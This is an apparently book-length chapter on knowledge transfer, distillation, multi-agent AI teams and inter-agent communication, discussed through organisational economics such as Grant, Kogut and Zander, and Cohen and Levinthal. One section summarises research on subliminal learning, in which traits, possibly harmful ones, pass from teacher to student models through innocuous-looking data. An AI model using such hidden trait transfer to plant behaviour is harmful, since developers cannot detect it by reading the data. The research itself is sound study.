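Busbridge and colleagues observed that improving the teacher eventually made a small student worse, an effect known as the capacity gap. In their equation, the student's error is the teacher's error plus a gap that grows as the teacher improves. If three teachers have errors of 2.5, 2.2 and 2.0, with gaps of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, their students' errors are 2.8, 2.7 and 2.8, so the middle teacher is best. This is much like the lack of absorptive capacity that Szulanski found to be the biggest barrier to transferring knowledge between units of a company. The comparison is imperfect because some students in these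 experiments did better than their teachers.

Rare skills are especially hard to teach by on-policy distillation, because the teacher grades only what the student writes. If the student uses a certain legal clause once in 100,000 answers and writes 300,000 answers during training, the teacher will grade the clause about three times. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a student with no knowledge of a field may start with almost no chance of producing the right words. The company therefore usually trains the student on material from the field first, which means doing some of the teaching twice.

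Training on text written by the teacher avoids this problem, but the student can pick up the teacher's style and confidence without its accuracy, as happened in earlier research that Thinking Machines Lab cites. A buyer who tries a few questions might not notice that the student is less accurate.

What the teacher knows also matters. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) tested models that act as their own teachers after seeing information such as the solution to a mathematics problem. This training made five reasoning models worse at competition mathematics, by up to 17 per cent in relative terms, which is equivalent to a score falling from 60 to about 50. Perhaps a teacher that has already seen the answer gives little weight to the checking and backtracking that a student needs to find it.

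### Traits that come along with the data

Distillation can also copy traits that nobody meant to teach, an effect that Cloud and colleagues called subliminal learning in 2025. They told a teacher model to love cats and had it continue lists of random numbers, then removed every continuation that contained anything other than numbers. A student fine-tuned on the remaining lists became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. The effect appeared when the teacher and student shared a base model.

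Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found subliminal learning for more animals, but the effect was fragile. They trained each student on 10,000 lists, using LoRA adapters of different widths. In one test, wolves appeared in 8.9 per cent of a Qwen model's answers before training and 50.4 per cent afterwards. When they removed the standard opening instructions used in training, the figure was only 12.9 per cent. The effect weakened when the adapter was very narrow or very wide, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. They found no effect in Llama 3.1.

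Calling the effect an artifact is a little too dismissive. With a different opening instruction, wolves appeared in up to 97.9 per cent of answers, and many developers use LoRA with one fixed instruction because it is convenient and needs little compute. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, whose training method is not public. A model could pick up a harmful habit the same way, such as approving risky contract clauses, and a developer might not discover it by reading the training data. Choosing a teacher from another model family could reduce the risk, although that rules out merging. Other researchers removed the effect by leaving out the tokens on which the teacher and student made different predictions.

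### Keeping rivals from copying

When Amara leaves the pump company, it loses her ability to hear when a bearing is failing. If the company has trained a model on recordings she labelled, it keeps at least part of that skill. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* offers a theory of what happens when AI captures local knowledge that people could not previously pass on. Those people lose some of their information advantage, which favours central control. The model also becomes worth protecting, because a stolen copy would work as well as the original.

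Many developers therefore limit what others can copy by selling access to a model while keeping its weights secret. Some also hide the model's reasoning or show only a summary of it, and their terms often forbid customers to train competing models on its answers.

| What the owner releases | What another developer can do |
|---|---|
| Weights | Copy the model exactly, fine-tune it or merge it with its relatives |
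| Probabilities for any text | Have the model grade a student's own writing |
| Answers with full reasoning | Train a student on complete solutions |
| Answers alone | Train a student on results without the steps |

Withholding the probabilities makes imitation harder but does not prevent it. If the estimate by Thinking Machines Lab is typical, an imitator who has only text needs perhaps 10 or 30 times as much computation. At £10 per million tokens, a million answers of 5,000 tokens each would cost £50,000, much less than training a large model. Contract terms may then be the main legal obstacle, and an owner may find it hard to prove that an unusually large customer is training a rival.

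Kogut and Zander worried that a firm that writes manuals for its second plant also helps its imitators. The owner of a model can run more copies without this risk, because copying the weights on its own computers reveals nothing to outsiders. Selling the model's answers, however, does help imitators, who can train their own models on them. The owner could avoid this by using the model only in its own business, but would lose the revenue from selling answers.

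Kogut and Zander's rule for choosing between a subsidiary and a licensee also changes. If teaching means only copying weights, it costs almost nothing for either recipient, and the choice depends on what the model is worth to each and on the expected loss from the licensee's opportunism. When the model is worth the same to both, any expected loss from opportunism is enough to favor the subsidiary. Opportunism therefore matters more to the decision when know-how is cheap to transfer, the opposite of what they found in their own cases. In practice, the model must still be adapted, which may well cost less for a subsidiary that already shares the owner's data and habits.

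In an earlier chapter, *Transformative AI and Firms*, Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs suggest that opportunism may matter less once machines carry out most transactions. That is hard to reconcile with how easily a customer's machines could collect a supplier's know-how. They also say that firms with AI might uncover their rivals' intellectual property so easily that hiding it no longer works. Outsourcing might then become more attractive, because a company would lose nothing by letting a supplier see what everyone can find out anyway.

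For now, some rivals can make better use of what they collect than others. Zander and Kogut found that the speed of imitation depended on what competitors already knew and on how continuously the innovator improved its product. The capacity gap suggests that the same is true of models, since a small student gains little from the best teacher. A rival whose own model is nearly as good can make the best use of the teacher's help, though it needs that help least. The owner can also defend its lead by continuing to improve its model, so that the student is always learning from an older version.

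## Comparisons of one AI agent with several

A developer with a trained model still has to choose how many copies to run on a task. Managers face a similar choice when they decide whether to give a job to one person or a team. Grant's theory is useful here because it is about combining knowledge rather than teaching it.

### Grant's four ways of combining knowledge

Grant described four ways for a firm to combine what its specialists know. With rules and directives, a specialist turns part of her knowledge into an instruction that others can follow without understanding it, as when the pump company's metallurgist sets a maximum load for a shaft. With sequencing, each specialist works in turn, so the metallurgist chooses the steel, the machinist cuts it, and they hardly need to talk. Routines are patterns of joint work that a team has practised until a small signal is enough to start them,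 as when a crew tests a pump together almost without speaking. In group problem solving, people meet to discuss a problem. Grant thought firms should keep meetings for unusual, complex and important tasks, because meetings take so much time.

All four ways need some common knowledge, such as a language, technical terms and a rough idea of who knows what. Common knowledge lets people combine the things they don't both know. If two people knew exactly the same things, they would gain nothing by combining their knowledge.

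Grant also proposed three tests of how well a firm combines knowledge. Efficiency is how fully it uses its specialists' knowledge relative to the effort of coordinating them. Scope is the range of specialized knowledge it combines, and flexibility is how readily it can add new knowledge or rearrange what it has. The tests can conflict, since a crew's practised routine may be very efficient but useless for a new kind of pump. Researchers have since used "knowledge integration" in many senses. Zahra, Neubaum and Hayton note in *What Do We Know About Knowledge Integration* that some treat it as a process that a firm can write down and prescribe, and others as an ability that it has to build up.

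### Where the AI counterparts differ

The AI counterparts of Grant's rules are instruction files, which tell an agent how to do its job, and schemas, which specify the format of its output, such as a date, a currency and an amount for every payment. They work much as Grant's rules do, except that an agent has to reread its instruction file for each new task.

A pipeline, in which each agent works on the previous one's output, is the counterpart of sequencing in a firm. Sequencing makes sense in a firm because each specialist has spent years learning her own stage. The agents in a pipeline usually run on the same model, so an agent that translates a document into Spanish, for example, is no better at Spanish than the agent that drafted it, and dividing the work doesn't reduce the learning required.

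Routines correspond to workflows that a developer has fixed in code or that a model has learned in training. Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, observes that records of agents' work often show the same pattern of planning, searching, solving and checking, which looks like a routine. But people repair and adjust a routine as they practise it, whereas a fixed workflow changes only when a developer edits it.

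The analogy with firms is weakest for group problem solving, which corresponds to discussion among agents. A committee is useful because its members know different things, but their time is expensive. Agents are cheap to run, but those on the same model know the same things and tend to make the same mistakes. Liu calls this pseudo-diversity, because the agents only appear to offer independent opinions.

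Agents that share weights therefore have almost perfect common knowledge and hardly any specialized knowledge, so on Grant's account they have very little to combine. Several of them may still do better than one by working at the same time, keeping shorter contexts, or making separate attempts that someone can compare. Liu argues that these gains have to exceed the costs of extra computation, supervision, and moving context between agents. He compares the cost of moving context to Coase's and Williamson's transaction costs.

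*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) separates an AI system into its model, the surrounding software that manages its context and actions, its environment, and the user who gives it authority. Most comparisons of one agent with several keep the model fixed and change only the surrounding software, so they test the process boundary.

### Gains and losses by task

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these comparisons, tested a single agent against four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without checking them. In a centralized team, an orchestrator assigned and reviewed the work. In a decentralized team, the agents discussed the task among themselves. A hybrid team had both an orchestrator and some discussion. Kim and colleagues ran nine models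 from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, 260 combinations in all. In the main experiment, every agent in a team used the same model.

The table shows the single agent's average score in per cent and how much higher or lower two kinds of team scored relative to it.

| Tasks | Single agent's score | Independent agents | Centralized team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial research | 34.9 | +57% | +81% |
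| Web research | 31.8 | −35% | 0% |
| Command-line work | 34.4 | +2% | −19% |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | −11% | −1% |
| Software repair | 52.2 | −15% | −3% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8 | −70% | −50% |

Agents that discussed the task did 75 per cent better than the single agent at financial research, 9 per cent better at web research and 6 per cent better at office tasks, but 42 per cent worse at planning. Averaged over all tasks and teams, the teams did 0.3 per cent worse than the single agent.

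The records of the agents' work help explain the extremes. To make a wall in the game Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the recipe took only a moment to look up and every agent could already see the inventory. In financial research, one agent could study regulation while others read company filings or assessed operations, and the orchestrator then combined three useful reports. Nickerson and Zenger expected markets to work well under similar conditions.

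Kim and colleagues limited the total number of steps, so each agent in a team had fewer steps than a single agent working alone. This is a fair way to compare teams with single agents at equal effort, but it may understate what a team can do for a customer willing to pay more for a better answer.

### What the overhead figures count

Kim and colleagues report a coordination overhead of 58 per cent for independent agents, 263 for decentralized teams, 285 for centralized teams and 515 for hybrid ones. It would be easy to read these figures as extra spending. The paper describes them as messages in one place and as token budgets in another, but they come from counts of reasoning turns, in which an agent thinks and then responds. The single agent took 7.2 turns on average and the hybrid team took 44.3, so the overhead is

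(44.3 − 7.2) / 7.2 = 5.15, or 515 per cent.

But turns vary in length. Kim and colleagues also state that they matched total reasoning at about 4,800 tokens per attempt. If so, the single agent wrote about 670 tokens per turn and the hybrid team about 110, so the team did the same amount of reasoning in smaller pieces. Yet they report five times as many successes per 1,000 tokens for the single agent, although it succeeded only slightly more often (47 per cent of the time, against 45). Both can be true if the success rate per token includes tokens that the reasoning total leaves out, perhaps the text that agents reread. The figure of 515 per cent therefore doesn't establish how much extra computation a hybrid team uses, which could be anything from very little to about five times the original, depending on what one counts.

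Kim and colleagues estimate that independent agents amplify errors 17-fold, but this figure measures extra work inferred from the records. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as the single agent did.

They also conclude that more agents seldom help once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 per cent of tasks. In their statistical model, with everything else at its average, the benefit of adding agents is proportional to

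0.040 − 0.236P,

where P is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above the average. The benefit is zero when P is 0.17, which they convert to a score of about 45 per cent. But the confidence interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if the second were exact, the turning point could be anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it. The 45 per cent rule did fit 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task in software repair and command-line work. It is a reasonable warning against adding agents to a job that one already does well, but probably not a precise threshold.

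### Replacing a team with skills

If agents on one model all know the same things, a single agent could play each role in turn. To test this, Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, turned each member of a team into a skill, a named set of instructions that one agent can choose to follow. Li writes the cost of coordinating a team as

team cost = tokens in all messages + T·c,

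where T is the number of rounds and c is the cost of synchronizing the agents in each round. A single agent avoids the second term, but it has to choose among its skills, so it is cheaper as long as choosing costs less than communicating.

Suppose four agents prepare the toolmaker's contract in one round each. Together they write 5,000 tokens, and each reads 1,500 tokens of brief and instructions (c), so the team uses 5,000 + 4 × 1,500 = 11,000 tokens. A single agent that does everything in one call reads the 1,500 tokens once, plus a list of its skills at about 30 tokens each. With four skills it uses 5,000 + 1,500 + 120 = 6,620 tokens, 40 per cent less than the team.

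Token use fell by 47 to 58 per cent in Li's experiments with GPT-4o-mini. On questions that required several facts, it fell from an average of 4,359 tokens to 1,816, and accuracy rose by 4 points. Accuracy fell by 2 points in school mathematics and did not change in programming. The programming result means little, because the test checked only whether the code was valid Python, not whether it worked.

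This works less well as the agent acquires more skills. Li asked two OpenAI models to pick the right skill from libraries of up to 200, and fitted the curve

accuracy = α / (1 + (S/κ)^γ),

where S is the number of skills, α is the accuracy with a small library, κ is the number of skills at which accuracy has fallen to half of α, and γ determines how steeply it falls. For GPT-4o-mini, κ was about 92, γ about 1.72 and α about 0.97. The model would therefore choose correctly about 90 per cent of the time from 20 skills, 78 per cent from 40, 45 per cent from 100 and 20 per cent from 200. GPT-4o reached half its maximum at about 84 skills. Li calls this a phase transition, but the fitted curve falls quite smoothly.

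With 100 skills, the toolmaker's agent would use 5,000 + 1,500 + 3,000 = 9,500 tokens, still fewer than the team, but it would choose the wrong skill more than half the time. In this example, wrong choices limit the size of the library well before the number of tokens needed to read it does. In Grant's terms, adding to the agent's scope eventually makes it less efficient.

Accuracy also depends on how similar the skills are. Both models chose perfectly among 20 clearly different skills, but their accuracy fell by 18 to 30 per cent when the 20 were ten pairs with similar descriptions. Choosing a group first and then a skill within it raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy in large libraries from about 45 per cent to about 84, and GPT-4o's from about 63 to 72. A large library therefore doesn't necessarily require more agents, because a single agent can search it in two steps. Li invented the skills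 for the experiment. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may well cope with larger libraries.

According to Li, a single agent can fully replace a team only if the team's agents can take turns, see the same history and use the same model. It cannot replace agents that make independent attempts at a problem, or agents that must keep secrets from each other, such as those of rival law firms.

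### Equal budgets

A team may do better than a single agent only because it uses more computation. To rule this out, Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave one agent and five kinds of team the same limit on thinking tokens, the text a model writes while reasoning. The agents in a team had to share this limit. The questions required several linked facts, such as where the director of a certain film went to school. The table shows average accuracy in per cent, over four models and two sets of questions, for the single agent and two of the teams.

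| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Pipeline | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 |

With a limit of 100 tokens, the models barely reasoned, and the teams may have gained from the extra answers they wrote, which did not count toward the limit. With higher limits, the single agent was ahead on average, but its lead over debate had almost vanished by 10,000 tokens. Tran and Kiela's title therefore overstates their results a little. They show that a team usually does no better than one agent on the same budget, and that a pipeline does somewhat worse.

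If anything, the comparison favoured the pipeline, because the models did not have to use their whole budget. With a limit of 1,000 thinking tokens, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 260 per question as a single agent and about 530 in a pipeline. The single agent still answered 33 per cent of the harder set of questions correctly, against 29 per cent for the pipeline. The pipeline considered about twice as many people, places and other names, which sometimes led it to an answer the single agent had missed but more often led it away from the question. Tran and Kiela also point to the information lost when agents exchange messages instead of sharing one context.

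Several agents did better than one in some cases. Debate between two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 47.0 per cent on the harder questions with a limit of 5,000 tokens, against 41.9 for the single agent and 45.5 for a single agent told to analyse the question first. The pipeline also overtook the single agent when Tran and Kiela replaced 70 per cent of the tokens in the context with random ones, but not when they added irrelevant sentences. A team may therefore be worth trying when the material is badly corrupted, but long or cluttered material alone is a weaker reason. These tests all used questions answered in text without tools, so the agents had no separate sources to search in parallel.

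### Parallel work

Parallel work can save time, but it seldom saves tokens. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had between 1 and 32 agents, all running the same Chinese model, build web applications such as an online shop. The average number of tokens per agent was lowest with about eight agents.

A team of eight agents can use the fewest tokens per agent and still cost more than one agent. If one agent builds the shop with 100,000 tokens and eight agents use 400,000, the figure per agent falls to 50,000, but the shop costs four times as much. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, total token use rose with every increase in the number of agents, so a customer who pays by the token and can wait should start with one. Their measure also doesn't include the quality of the application, which they assess separately.

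Teams may do better if the agents share their work as they go. In *AgentFugue* (2026), agents working in parallel on long research tasks posted their reasoning to a common hub, and the team's score rose as more agents joined. However, each new agent also added computation, so the result does not show how teams of different sizes compare at equal budgets. In Liu's experiments, which include a simulation of 8,000 tasks and some runs with real agents, teams that kept a shared record also did better than those that imitated human committees. The simulation is weaker evidence than the real runs because its results depend on the costs Liu assigned to each kind of team.

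### Teams of different models

Separate attempts are useful only if the agents make different mistakes. Statisticians estimate the number of independent opinions that N correlated ones are worth by

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between them. Sixteen agents with a correlation of 0.8 are worth 16 / 13, or about 1.2 independent agents, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 1.25. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports similarly low ceilings for debates on three difficult tests. A team of agents on one model was worth at most 1.2 to 1.7 agents, while the ceiling for teams that mixed Qwen, Llama and Ministral models was between 1.8 and 2.9. Agents from the same family of models also agreed with each other more often.

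Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, tested two ways of making agents differ, separately and together. They gave agents different personas, such as an expert mathematician or a careful logician, and used three different models with 7 or 8 billion weights each. The agents voted on the answers to seven tests. The best average score for identical agents was 65.5 per cent. Personas alone raised it to 66.0, different models alone to 71.5, and both together to 76.9. Two agents with different models and personas did slightly better than 16 identical ones.

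The half-point gain from personas is what we would expect from Grant's account of common knowledge, since a new job title gives a model no new knowledge. The larger gain from mixing models is evidence about the model boundary, and it favours keeping several sets of weights. But Yang and colleagues compared the mixed teams with the average of the three models, not with the best of them. If the models scored 75, 65 and 55 alone, a mixed team that scored 70 would beat their average of 65 but do worse than the best model. They also matched the number of model calls but not the number of tokens.

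Kim and colleagues made the stricter comparison in a small additional test on web research, setting 13 mixed teams against teams that used only the stronger model. The mixed teams with an orchestrator scored 12.6 points lower on average, and those that worked by discussion scored 2 points higher, mostly because of the stronger model. The test covered only one set of tasks, but it suggests that a developer with access to one clearly better model should usually give it the whole job. Mixing makes more sense when several models are about equally good and fail on different questions. A developer can combine models from Alibaba, Meta and Mistral without negotiating with any of them, because each company has published weights that outsiders can download.

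## What is lost when AI components exchange text

Agents in a team usually communicate by writing to each other. Tran and Kiela attributed part of their teams' poor results to information missing from the messages. Writing a message is a form of codification, and the receiver has only the sender's words to work from.

### From internal state to words

When a language model reads a document, each of its layers computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, and stores them in a cache. As the model continues, it uses the keys to find relevant earlier tokens and takes information from their values, so the cache is in effect its working memory of the document. The model writes a message by choosing one token at a time, and the receiving model builds its own cache from that message.

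A token chosen from 130,000 possibilities conveys at most log₂ 130,000, or about 17 bits. For the same token, the sending model's last layer may hold 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, about 4,000 times as many bits. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of ways for models to exchange internal states, puts the ratio between 1,000 and 10,000.

These ratios greatly exaggerate the loss. A model computes its internal state from its weights and the text it has read, so a second copy that reads the same text will compute essentially the same state. If the agent that drafts the toolmaker's contract forwards the whole brief with its draft to a translating agent on the same model, the only loss is the time it takes to read them. Information is lost when the sender leaves something out. It can also be lost when the receiver is a different model, which may not have learned what the sender did about, say, Spanish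 contract law.

### The data-processing inequality

Let Y be the right answer to a task, C everything in the sender's context, and M a message that the sender computes from C. The data-processing inequality, which Tran and Kiela use to explain why a single agent should do at least as well as a team, is

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C).

Here I(Y; M) = H(Y) − H(Y | M) is the information the message gives about the answer. H(Y) = −Σ p log₂ p measures uncertainty about the answer in bits, and H(Y | M) is the average uncertainty that remains after reading the message. In words, a summary can't reveal more about the answer than the material it summarizes.

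Suppose the toolmaker's brief specifies whether the price is in pounds or euros and whether the first price rise comes in the first year or the second. If the four combinations are equally likely beforehand, the brief removes 2 bits of uncertainty. The drafting service's message mentions only the currency, so it removes 1 bit. A spreadsheet service that works from this message has to guess the year and will get the payments right half the time. A translation service that only needs to choose between *libras* and *euros* loses nothing. The loss therefore depends on the receiver's task, and equals the information about Y that C would still add for someone who already has M.

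The inequality is a theorem, but it applies to real agents only under certain assumptions. The message can contain new information if the sender looks up something the single agent never sees. *PACE* (2026) adds that the comparison requires a fixed total reasoning budget and a single agent that reasons as well over a long context as over a short one. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) makes a similar point about Tran and Kiela's assumption that the agent uses its context perfectly. An agent that overlooks a line in a 200-page brief may do better with a short message from an agent that found it.

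The inequality also doesn't account for the effort of using information. The number 8,051 determines its prime factors, so a message giving them as 83 and 97 adds no information in this sense, though it saves the reader some arithmetic. Conversely, in the controlled tests in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026), models sometimes struggled to use messages that contained everything they needed, though short messages sometimes worked as well as an exchange of questions and answers.

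### Codes that fit one department

Economists have studied a similar loss between the departments of a company. In *Language and the Theory of the Firm*, Crémer, Garicano and Prat (2007) describe a salesman who passes customers' problems to an engineer. The two can learn only a limited number of words, so a word may cover several problems, and the engineer has to search among them for the right one. The expected cost of searching is

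D = Σ pₖ · d(nₖ),

where pₖ is how often the salesman uses word k, nₖ is the number of problems it covers, and d is the cost of searching among that many. The best code has precise words for common problems and vague ones for rare problems.

Suppose that two departments of a pump company each have two words for three faults: leaks, noise and overheating. The length of a search is the number of faults the word covers. In the first department, 80 per cent of problems are leaks and the other two faults make up 10 per cent each. Its best code has one word for leaks and one for everything else, which gives an average search length of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. In the second department, 80 per cent of problems are overheating, so its best code has one word for overheating and one for everything else, and its average is also 1.2. If both use the first department's code, the second department's average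 rises to 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.9. With equal numbers of customers, the overall average is 1.55, and no other shared code gives a shorter one. A shared code is better only if working together is worth more than the extra 0.35.

Crémer and colleagues conclude that departments should either share a whole code or have entirely separate ones. Codes that overlap in part are never best in their model, because anyone who talks to both departments has to fit both dialects into the same limited vocabulary. The company can also keep separate codes and pay a manager to translate. A 2006 draft of the article includes an example of the harm separate codes can do without a translator. In 1994, American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq. The Air Force counted helicopters as "aircraft" but Army pilots did not, so the Army pilots didn't think they were breaking the rules of the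 no-fly zone.

Natural language resembles the common code in this theory, since almost every language model can read it and nobody designed it for one kind of work. But a model isn't limited to a few words, so it can describe a fault as precisely as necessary by writing a longer message. The drawback of a common language is mostly the extra time and tokens. A model can also learn a special notation for one job and still write ordinary English, which removes much of the argument against dialects. The closest counterpart of a department's private code is the cache, which suits the model that made it and is of little use to most others. Different models usually need a translator to exchange caches, as *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) notes, while copies of one model can share them directly.

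### Passing internal states directly

Ramesh and Li (2025), in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, came closest to measuring what text loses. They gave one copy of a Llama model with 3 billion weights a fact, such as that Alice was at the Acropolis of Athens, and asked another copy a question that depended on it, such as which country she was in. Without communication, the second copy answered none of 100 such questions correctly. It answered 69 correctly with a written message from the first copy, and 78 when Ramesh and Li instead replaced its internal encoding of the last token at one layer with the first copy's, which required no training. A single model that read both the fact and the question answered 84 correctly.

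The direct exchange recovered 9 of the 15 points separating the written message from the single model. The single model also got its information as text, and the second copy would have had the same information if the first had forwarded its prompt. The 15-point gap therefore came from what the first copy wrote, not from a limit of English. The paper gives margins of error below half a point, which seem much too small, because a score of 69 out of 100 is uncertain by about 9 points.

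Ramesh and Li also connected two different Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion weights, and tested them in 57 academic subjects. Passing internal states between the models beat a written debate in 48 of them. On the tasks where they compared the two methods most closely, passing internal states used less than a quarter of the computation that debate did. Debate scored higher on school mathematics, 75 per cent to 64, perhaps because writing out the steps itself helps there.

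Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, had two models read the same question, then used a network called a fuser to translate the first model's cache and add it to the second's. They trained only the fuser, on 500,000 examples. The models didn't need the same architecture, and the method worked between Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. In one test, a Qwen model with about 0.5 billion weights helped a newer one with about 0.6 billion. Exchanging text took 1.6 seconds, 1.3 of which the first model spent writing 80 tokens. Exchanging caches took 0.45 seconds, including 0.09 for the fuser. The table shows average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests.

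| Arrangement | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Receiving model alone | 37.0 |
| Receiving model after fine-tuning | 41.5 |
| Text message from the other model | 42.6 |
| Fuser connected to a copy of the receiving model | 46.4 |
| Fuser connected to the other model | 48.0 |

The fuser did 5.4 points better than text, but most of this gain probably comes from training. Connecting the fuser to a copy of the receiving model beat the text message by nearly 4 points, even though a copy that has read the same question provides no new information. The other model's different knowledge added only about 1.5 points. A fairer test would also train the models to write and read messages. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) argues more generally that a rise in accuracy doesn't prove that the receiver used information from the sender.

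Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, had agents work together without exchanging text. The agents run on copies of one model, so no training is needed. Each agent feeds its last layer's output back in as its next input, without choosing words, for up to 80 steps, and then passes its whole cache to the next agent. Only the last agent writes an answer. On nine tests of reasoning, knowledge and programming, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver working this way were on average 2.8 per cent more accurate than the same team using text. For a team whose specialists reported to a summarizer, the gain was 4.6 per cent. Both teams were about four times as fast as with text. A single agent was usually faster still, but less accurate.

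Zou and colleagues calculate that one of these wordless steps can hold about as much information as 236 tokens of text in a model with 4 billion weights, and more in larger models. If the next agent needed most of that information, we would expect a much larger gain than 2.8 per cent. Later work also suggests that much of the cache is redundant. *Selective and Hybrid-State Communication for Latent Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that agents can pass on only selected parts of the cache with little loss of performance, and the method in *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) sends the cache of a single layer.

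Different models can sometimes share caches without a trained translator if the caches have the same shape. *Think Before You Speak* (Khare, 2026) averaged the caches of two 36-layer Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion weights. When the larger model helped the smaller one this way, the average score on four tests was 74.5 per cent, compared with 72.5 for a written hint and 73.6 for the larger model alone. On one of the tests, the first word of the answer came about twelve times faster, after 0.12 seconds instead of 1.5, but the whole answer took 2.6 seconds instead of 3.9.

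When the smaller model helped the larger one, a written hint scored 75.6 per cent, against 74.3 for the best mixture of the two models' caches on each test. Replacing the larger model's cache entirely with the smaller one's cut its score on a science test from 91 to 39 per cent. Caches of the same shape can evidently still use different codes, much as the Army and the Air Force mean different things by "aircraft". *Swarm Telepathy* (2026) describes a trained translator for models from different families, which is more general but takes more resources.

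### What text makes possible

A translator from one model to another works in one direction, so connecting n models directly takes n(n − 1) translators. Ten models need 90, and replacing one model means training 18 new translators. In the experiment by Fu and colleagues, the fuser had 478 million weights, four fifths as many as the model it served. A developer whose models exchange text can replace any of them without training the others, although it should still test the new combination. The toolmaker could buy a drafting model from one company and a translation model from another, and replace the translation model next year.

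Direct exchange also requires access to a model's internals, which many companies withhold to make imitation harder. Exchanging text lets each company choose what to disclose. A law firm's agent, for example, can send a quotation without sending the client's file. Fu and colleagues suggest that passing caches could protect privacy because it transmits no readable text, but this hides the content mainly from people. A model that can use the cache to answer questions about a document can probably also answer questions the sender didn't want answered.

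People can also check text. The toolmaker's lawyer might notice *consideración* in a Spanish draft, but she could not find it in a cache. Zou and colleagues offer a debugging mode that converts their agents' internal steps into words. This helps, but the conversion can leave things out, just as an ordinary message can, and it may not show which part the next agent used. Ramesh and Li accept some loss of readability in exchange for passing on more information. For a contract worth £500,000, that loss matters much more than a delay of a second or two while one agent writes to another. *HyLaT* (2026) describes a compromise in which agents exchange both text and internal states, but the text may leave out things that affect the answer.

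Structured text formats reduce the loss. If the drafting service has to fill in a field for the year of the first price rise, it can't omit that year. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent protocol standardize how agents exchange messages and use tools, so a new component can join without a special connection to each of the others. But a fixed format works only for questions its designer foresaw, and Fu and colleagues argue that such templates are too rigid for open-ended work.

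Shared files work better for questions nobody foresaw, because the receiver can go back to the source. Suppose the toolmaker's brief is 10,000 tokens long and reading costs £2 per million tokens, so reading the brief costs 2 pence. Putting the first price rise in the wrong year changes the five payments by about £15,900 in total. Rereading the brief therefore pays for itself if it prevents one such mistake in about 800,000 contracts. Rereading is harder to justify when many agents do it with a huge file for small tasks.

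Liu tested shared records in 12 runs with commercial models on jobs such as legal review and software repair. Agents with a shared record scored 94 for quality, compared with 92 for a single agent and 89 for a pipeline. With so few runs, the two-point lead over a single agent is too small to trust, and the shared record scored much worse on Liu's measure of the overhead of moving context. With weaker open models, it did worse than the pipeline. A shared record can reduce what gets lost between agents, but Liu warns that every agent may accept an error in it as true, so someone still has to check what goes into it.

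## How much a coordinator must know

Checking or combining other people's work takes some knowledge of it. If an orchestrator had to know as much as all its specialists together, it might as well do the work itself. Research on how firms use outside knowledge partly supports Ngo's view that combining services takes broad understanding, but experiments with small orchestrators suggest that some parts of coordination need little knowledge.

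### Absorptive capacity

*Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) defines its title term as a firm's ability to recognize the value of new outside information, take it in and put it to commercial use. It argues that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows about related subjects. It cites a study in which students who already knew Pascal learned Lisp, another programming language, much more effectively than students who were new to programming. Szulanski found that a lack of such related knowledge was the biggest barrier to transfers within companies.

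Because learning builds on earlier learning, a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never catch up. Learning the subject later costs the firm more, and the firm gets worse at noticing what it is missing. Cohen and Levinthal call this lockout. A manager who hires experts has a similar problem, since judging an expert's advice takes some knowledge of the field.

Many firms rely on a gatekeeper, someone who follows outside research and explains it to colleagues. Cohen and Levinthal pointed out that this works only if the colleagues know enough to understand the explanations. They also counted knowing who knows what as part of absorptive capacity. They doubted that a firm could buy absorptive capacity simply by hiring staff or consultants, because newcomers don't know the firm's routines and problems, which are partly tacit.

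To test the theory, Cohen and Levinthal reasoned that firms do research partly to be able to learn from others, and so should do more of it where outside knowledge is harder to use. Their data covered research spending by 1,719 business units of 318 American firms between 1975 and 1977. Laboratory managers had rated, on a seven-point scale, how relevant each of eleven sciences was to progress in their line of business. Cohen and Levinthal assumed that basic sciences such as physics are harder for a firm to learn from than applied ones such as metallurgy, because basic findings are less closely tailored to the firm's needs.

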